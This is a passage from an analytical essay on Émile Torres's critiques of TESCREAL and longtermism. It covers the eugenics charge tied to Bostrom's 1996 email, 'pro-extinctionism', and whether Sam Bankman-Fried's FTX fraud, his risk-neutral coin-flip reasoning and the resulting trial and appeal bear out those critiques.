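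The history is accurate for the first four movements but less so for effective altruism. Torres suggests seeing effective altruism as the result of Rationalists turning to ethics. But it started with donations to fight poverty, and Peter Singer influenced its founders more than mailing lists about immortality did. The Rationalist and effective altruist communities later overlapped heavily, especially among people who worked on AI.

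The Truthdig article also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Since longtermism came out of effective altruism, almost every longtermist is linked to two of the seven ideologies and is a TESCREAList by the second definition, even one who finds transhumanism ridiculous.

Gebru and Torres's paper, published in First Monday in April 2024, is more careful on this point. Globaia, whose glossary of the seven movements follows the paper, notes that people associated with the movements don't all hold every view, and that many who work on AI don't know how close they are to any of them. The paper is about the ideas behind the race to AGI, and its practical advice doesn't depend on the acronym. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, because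 they know what it should do and under what conditions, but that nobody can run the same kind of test on a system meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks and to give up on AGI.

One can accept that advice without believing anything about Extropians. The advice also counts against Brennan's conclusion that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Brennan had some reason to think so, because Torres had raised the idea of completely halting innovation in Aeon and had called elsewhere for an end to economic growth. Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, whereas 96% do now. A commenter in *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism*, a forum thread, observed that Torres's alternative would probably mean shrinking economies, which most people would find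 at least as strange as longtermism. These are fair objections to what Torres wrote in 2021, but they don't apply to a proposal to build an AI that reads X-rays instead of one that does everything.

### Bostrom's email and the charge of eugenics

The paper's most serious claim, according to DAIR's page about it, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the moral framework behind much AGI research comes from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling heredity. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of it, according to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). The first wave relied on selective breeding and sometimes on force. California alone sterilized some 20,000 people against their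 will between 1909 and 1979. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which promised to let parents choose their children's traits.

Bostrom's email became the best-known evidence. In 1996, as a 23-year-old student, he told the Extropians' mailing list that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Torres found the message in 2022 and wrote to the people in the thread, one of whom confirmed it was real. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom then published the email in January 2023 with an apology. He repudiated it and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups.

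Torres's article about the email, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, appeared in Truthdig later that month. In it, Torres says that a single statement shouldn't define a life, and that an earlier draft had used the email only as background. Torres bases the argument on what Bostrom wrote after the email. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile". In 2017 he and Sandberg again wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. One of the studies they cited compared the test scores of black and white Americans.

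Torres ends the 2002 quotation too early, leaving out the lines in which Bostrom mostly dismisses the worry he has raised. Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had in fact risen dramatically over the past century, and that human evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before genetic engineering makes it irrelevant. Still, the missing lines help Torres in one respect, because in them Bostrom expects that parents will soon be able to select for intelligence. In 2014 he co-wrote a paper estimating that ten rounds of embryo selection could raise IQ by as much as 130 points.

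Whether this is eugenics depends on how broadly the word is defined. Some philosophers who favor such choices call their own view "liberal eugenics", and Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. So transhumanism does descend from eugenics. But the first wave was monstrous mainly because governments decided who could have children, and Bostrom's writings on transhumanism condemn both the coercion and the racism. Balwit compared the case to medicine, which also has a history of abuse. Torres replies to this kind of defense that the old attitudes survive regardless of official statements. Bostrom's email and his careless apology are evidence about Bostrom and, to a lesser degree, about a mailing list in the 1990s, but they are little evidence about someone who joined effective altruism in 2015 to give money to malaria charities.

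### Do shared origins mean shared beliefs?

Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label gets something right. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted. Outsiders to Silicon Valley are in the peasant's position, and the acronym can help them identify the assumptions the two men share.

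Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Brennan seems clearly right that an effective altruist who worries that AI will kill people need not want to become posthuman or settle other planets. Torres has answered a related point by saying that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true of their leaders, but a legislator deciding whether to license AI labs will care much more about where the two groups disagree.

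James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres's former think tank, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" likens the critique to a conspiracy theory and defends a socialist tradition of enthusiasm for technology. They made the same case in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*, which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". "Conspiracy" is unfair to the First Monday paper, which doesn't allege a secret plan. But Hughes is a good counterexample to the TESCREAL bundle, because he has been a transhumanist for decades and wants enhancement technologies to be publicly funded and available to everyone.

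### "Pro-extinctionism"

Torres has since restated the charge about posthumans in starker terms. In their 2023 history *Human Extinction*, they distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who only wants intelligence to continue has no reason to fear terminal extinction. By 2025 Torres was calling people who would accept or welcome our replacement by digital beings "pro-extinctionists" and warning that the view was spreading in Silicon Valley.

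Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives the charge some support, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. If posthumans replaced us and flourished, he would not have to call it an existential catastrophe. But in its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and clearly expected the answer to be no. Accepting a definition that allows for our replacement is also very different from wanting people to die.

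"Extinction" can refer to two very different events. Machines might kill everybody, or parents might choose enhancements for their children over many generations, until their descendants are no longer *Homo sapiens*, without anybody dying early. Torres can reply that the real transition is unlikely to be so gentle, since people who declined enhancement would have to live beside much more powerful beings. But if even the gentle version would be a tragedy, then the species must have value beyond that of the people in it. Torres rejected a very similar idea in Aeon, the longtermist view that humanity has a potential of its own.

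## Did the collapse of FTX prove Torres right?

FTX, the company behind one of longtermism's largest fortunes, went bankrupt thirteen months after the Aeon essay. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that was also FTX's largest customer. On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda and elsewhere, and FTX couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024).

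Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism began when he was a student at MIT. He was considering a career in animal welfare when MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he could do more good by making a fortune and giving it away, a strategy called "earning to give". *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, in Daily Nous, retold the story soon after the collapse. In 2022 Bankman-Fried told the New Yorker that he had never been interested in helping the global poor and that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism. He set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, and its team included MacAskill and Beckstead.

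Torres responded in Salon on 20 November 2022 with *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*. Torres wrote that critics like them "saw this coming from miles away". By "this" they meant something very bad that would seriously harm real people in the name of longtermism, not the fall of Bankman-Fried's empire in particular. They were most surprised that longtermism's first major blunder wasn't even worse. Torres was tentative about Bankman-Fried's motive in the article itself, writing that longtermism "may have led him" to think a little fraud was acceptable for the greater cosmic good, but the subtitle omits the "may".

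Others also blamed the movement's ideas, though not always the same ones. Alice Crary drew a lesson similar to Torres's. Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, called for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial", meaning effective altruism as a whole. Matthews (2022), in the Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, blamed an immature culture that had not learned from older charitable institutions, and wrote that he didn't think the problem was longtermism as such or earning to give. Proof that effective altruists were wrong to trust Bankman-Fried is therefore not enough to support Torres's claim of vindication.

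### How much did Torres predict?

Torres was right that real people would be harmed. Some of Bankman-Fried's investments later did well, including a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the proceeds helped repay customers. But the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, refused to treat this as a reason for leniency. In *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, White quotes Kaplan comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying the money back.

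The claim is vague as a forecast, though, because it doesn't specify a date or a kind of harm. Almost any disaster involving a prominent longtermist would have fulfilled it. In Aeon, Torres had worried about neglect of the poor and the climate, mass surveillance, and killing on a huge scale to prevent extinction. FTX's misuse of its customers' deposits doesn't much resemble any of these.

The phrase "in the name of longtermism" is a bigger problem, because Bankman-Fried didn't defend the fraud as a sacrifice for future generations. He told the jury that he had not defrauded anyone, and that his biggest mistake was not setting up a team to manage risk. If longtermism motivated him, we have to infer that from what he said and did elsewhere.

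Torres still deserves some credit. Balwit had found the warnings against doing harm reassuring, but they didn't stop Bankman-Fried, who was close to the people who issued them. But plenty of people, including Bernie Madoff, have committed enormous frauds without any interest in the far future. We can't tell from a single case whether longtermists are more likely to steal than other people who are handed billions of dollars.

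### "Mostly a front"

Days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked Bankman-Fried in an exchange of messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He answered "Yeah", and added that this was a lot of it but not all. If he was talking about effective altruism, he had used the movement to improve his reputation, and longtermism explains very little about his crimes.

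Eden Lin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, read the exchange differently. When Piper reminded Bankman-Fried that he had said in an earlier conversation that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, he replied that this was "not true, not really". Lin thought Bankman-Fried had faked respect for ordinary moral rules in that earlier conversation and may have been a sincere utilitarian all along. Torres agreed in the same thread, citing a spokesperson who had told the New Yorker that Bankman-Fried deeply believed in effective altruism and always had.

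Other commenters disagreed with Lin. Joseph Rachiele noted that in the earlier conversation Bankman-Fried had said both that there must be some line one doesn't cross and that a harmful business makes it harder to find partners for good causes. Rachiele thought Bankman-Fried was taking back only the second claim. A commenter called Jen thought he cared mainly about not looking like a "sketchy" loser.

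Lin's reading fits the order of the messages best, and it is more damaging to effective altruism because it implies that Bankman-Fried was a believer. But it doesn't show that longtermism was the cause, since a utilitarian who cared only about people alive today could have faked the same respect for rules. The messages are also weak evidence of Bankman-Fried's philosophy, because he sent them to a reporter after his disgrace, in what he later said he had thought was a private conversation.

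### What Caroline Ellison told the jury

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda from 2021 and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off, gave better evidence. She testified in October 2023 that he was a utilitarian who thought only maximizing utility mattered morally, and that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit that framework. Weiss (2023), in *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, reports her saying that when she joined the firm she wouldn't have believed she would later send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money. She said she became more willing to lie and steal under his management.

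Ellison also said that Bankman-Fried would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it more than twice as good. He applied a milder version of this attitude to business. White reports in *The FTX trial, day five* that in 2021 Bankman-Fried asked Ellison to assess the risk of putting another $3 billion into venture investments. He made the investments even though she concluded that repayment would be almost impossible if Alameda's lenders all called in their loans at once, and believed that the firm would then have to use FTX customers' money.

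Ellison had pleaded guilty and was testifying under a cooperation agreement, so she had a reason to present the crimes as Bankman-Fried's idea. But he had publicly described the same attitude to risk months before FTX fell, which makes her account of it easy to believe. She described utilitarianism without fixed rules and a taste for gambling, and she didn't need to mention longtermism to explain either.

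### Cowen's bet

The public conversation was in March 2022 with the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked whether a Benthamite, a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its expected value, however widely the possible results are spread. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of making it all disappear, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Cowen (2024) reprinted the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* on the day Bankman-Fried was sentenced.

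If the Earth as it stands is worth 1, a single round has an expected value of

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

A risk-neutral player should therefore accept, and for the same reason should accept again after every win. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the starting value. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. The average exceeds the starting value only because that one outcome has 1,024 Earths, while all the others leave an empty universe. After a hundred rounds the expected value is about 7.2 times the starting value, and the chance of survival is roughly 6 in 10³⁰.

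Cowen objected that someone who keeps playing is almost sure to end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that the player might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

Someone can refuse this bet and still be a utilitarian about everything else, by caring about risk as well as the average. Suppose that a world twice as large counts as only 1.41 times as good (the square root of two). One round is then worth 0.51 × 1.41, or about 0.72, which is less than the 1 we get by keeping the Earth we have. People who dislike gambling with everything they own reason in roughly this way. Some indifference to risk makes sense for donors, because the thousandth mosquito net protects about as many people as the first, whereas a second yacht adds less to its owner's life than the first did. That argument is much weaker when the stake is everything there is, or when it belongs to people who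 haven't agreed to the bet, like the Earth's population in Cowen's game or the FTX customers whose money funded Alameda.

This reasoning doesn't require longtermism. Somebody who cared only about people alive today, and added up their wellbeing, would get the same expected value of 1.02 and accept the bet. A longtermist might well refuse it. If the game doubles only the present population, losing the Earth would eliminate the whole future, while winning would add very little by comparison. Bostrom's maxipok rule forbids the bet because every round carries a 49% chance of extinction.

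Bankman-Fried did think about the long term when he answered. He wanted to assume that the two Earths were in separate universes, because otherwise people might have settled the second one eventually anyway. But he said yes because he was risk neutral. The objection about fanaticism applies to repeated play as much as to Bostrom's sum. It is a good objection to a way of making decisions, but one that many longtermists share with people who have no view about the far future.

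### Ambition, altruism and the money

At the sentencing in March 2024, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, said that his client made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice, out of a desire to do the most good. The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, answered that Bankman-Fried would do it again if the math seemed to justify it. Kaplan largely agreed with Roos. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that he called the coin flip a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the case. He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

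Kaplan, however, didn't think the calculations served altruism. "The goal was power and influence," he said, as reported in *Who is Sam Bankman-Fried*. Rowe (2024) put Bankman-Fried's political donations at over $93 million in *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis*. Bankman-Fried had also told Ellison he had a 5% chance of becoming president. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and regretted only a bad bet on the chance of getting caught, which is a bet ordinary embezzlers also make.

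The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Writing for a three-judge panel in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Parker (2026) found that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for investments, Alameda's losses, political contributions, personal real estate and "a lavish lifestyle". Bankman-Fried had argued that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have been repaid. Parker answered that fraud doesn't require intent to cause a loss, so a sincere belief that the victims would gain in the end is no defense. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

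These expenses fit self-interest better than longtermism, which gives no obvious reason to buy real estate in the Bahamas with stolen deposits. They don't rule out mixed motives, because a longtermist could want political power to protect the future, and people easily persuade themselves that what is good for them is good for the world. Kaplan had to assess how dangerous Bankman-Fried was, and the appeals court had to decide whether his trial was fair. Neither was trying to settle whether he acted from self-interest or longtermism.

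On the evidence, Sam Bankman-Fried's reckless attitude to risk and contempt for ordinary rules explain the crime better than his views about the far future. This attitude to risk was utilitarian in style, and his ambition gave him plenty of reason to act on it. Longtermism may have helped him feel that the stakes were high enough, but nobody has produced a message or a witness showing that it was decisive.

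### MacAskill's answer

MacAskill responded within days. If Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had deceived people and committed fraud, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", which had for years stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral limits. He added that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He conceded that Bankman-Fried had gained goodwill from his association with ideas MacAskill had spent a career promoting, and said he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

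He was right about the published principles, and a fraud that ruins the movement's name and bankrupts its donor is a terrible way to serve its goals. But the Daily Nous post doubted how firmly MacAskill held the principles himself, since his book says only that doing harm for the best outcome is "plausibly" wrong. The post also quotes the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who complains that after each disaster utilitarians blame misguided practitioners and never count the damage their theory is likely to do once people apply it. Since utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, they should surely count that damage too. Schliesser's complaint seems to me stronger than Torres's, because it fits what Ellison described and doesn't depend on showing that Bankman-Fried was thinking about the far future.

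In April 2024 MacAskill returned to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum and doubted that a careful calculation lay behind the fraud. He cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed white-collar criminals and found that they had seldom weighed the costs and benefits of what they did. If that is true of Bankman-Fried, Kaplan and Torres both credit him with more reasoning than he did. Ellison's evidence that he asked for a risk analysis before an investment doesn't show that he calculated whether to steal.

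### Did the movement ignore its critics?

Torres also complained that effective altruists had habitually dismissed critics as attacking a straw man or arguing in bad faith, and that none of the movement's leaders had taken the warnings seriously. The first complaint is partly true, but some of the accusations had a basis, because Torres did cut important sentences from quotations. Effective altruists did not ignore the essay, since Balwit and Belfield both answered Torres at length and several commenters on the forum conceded points. But neither Balwit nor Belfield led the movement, and nothing in their replies suggests that the criticism changed how the movement handled money or power.

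Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are a more troubling case, because they worked in the field. *Democratising Risk*, their paper posted in December 2021, criticized a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk built on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, much the same three ideas Torres had identified. They argued that a small group with unusual values shouldn't decide which risks everyone else runs. They wrote in an accompanying post on the Effective Altruism Forum that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, for fear of offending the field's funders. They said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

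Defenders can reply that reviewers often advise against publishing a paper they think is weak, that Cremer and Kemp did publish, and that the forum gave their post a large audience. In 2022 effective altruists also offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. These are signs of openness, but if most of the money in a field comes from a few donors, researchers may keep quiet without anybody threatening them, and an essay prize doesn't remove that pressure.

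The warnings that could have helped most were about how Bankman-Fried ran Alameda. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of his early colleagues had given such warnings to leading effective altruists from 2018 on. Effective altruists could have acted on them without taking any view on posthumans or the value of future lives, but somebody would have needed the authority to investigate a major donor and the willingness to lose his money, which is close to what Matthews meant by growing up.

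### Changes after FTX

The Future Fund's whole team, including MacAskill and Beckstead, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022, and that its projects would become independent organizations. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards.

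Splitting up Effective Ventures makes one donor's disgrace less likely to endanger every project at once. It does less to reduce the dependence on a few rich donors that worried Cremer and Kemp. The reforms also do not change longtermism itself, as one would expect from people who think Bankman-Fried betrayed their principles. Some longtermists have since revised the doctrine for other reasons. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from MacAskill's Forethought, argues against maxipok on the grounds that futures in which humanity survives can still differ enormously in value. Torres is unlikely to be reassured, because the paper still argues for putting the far future first.
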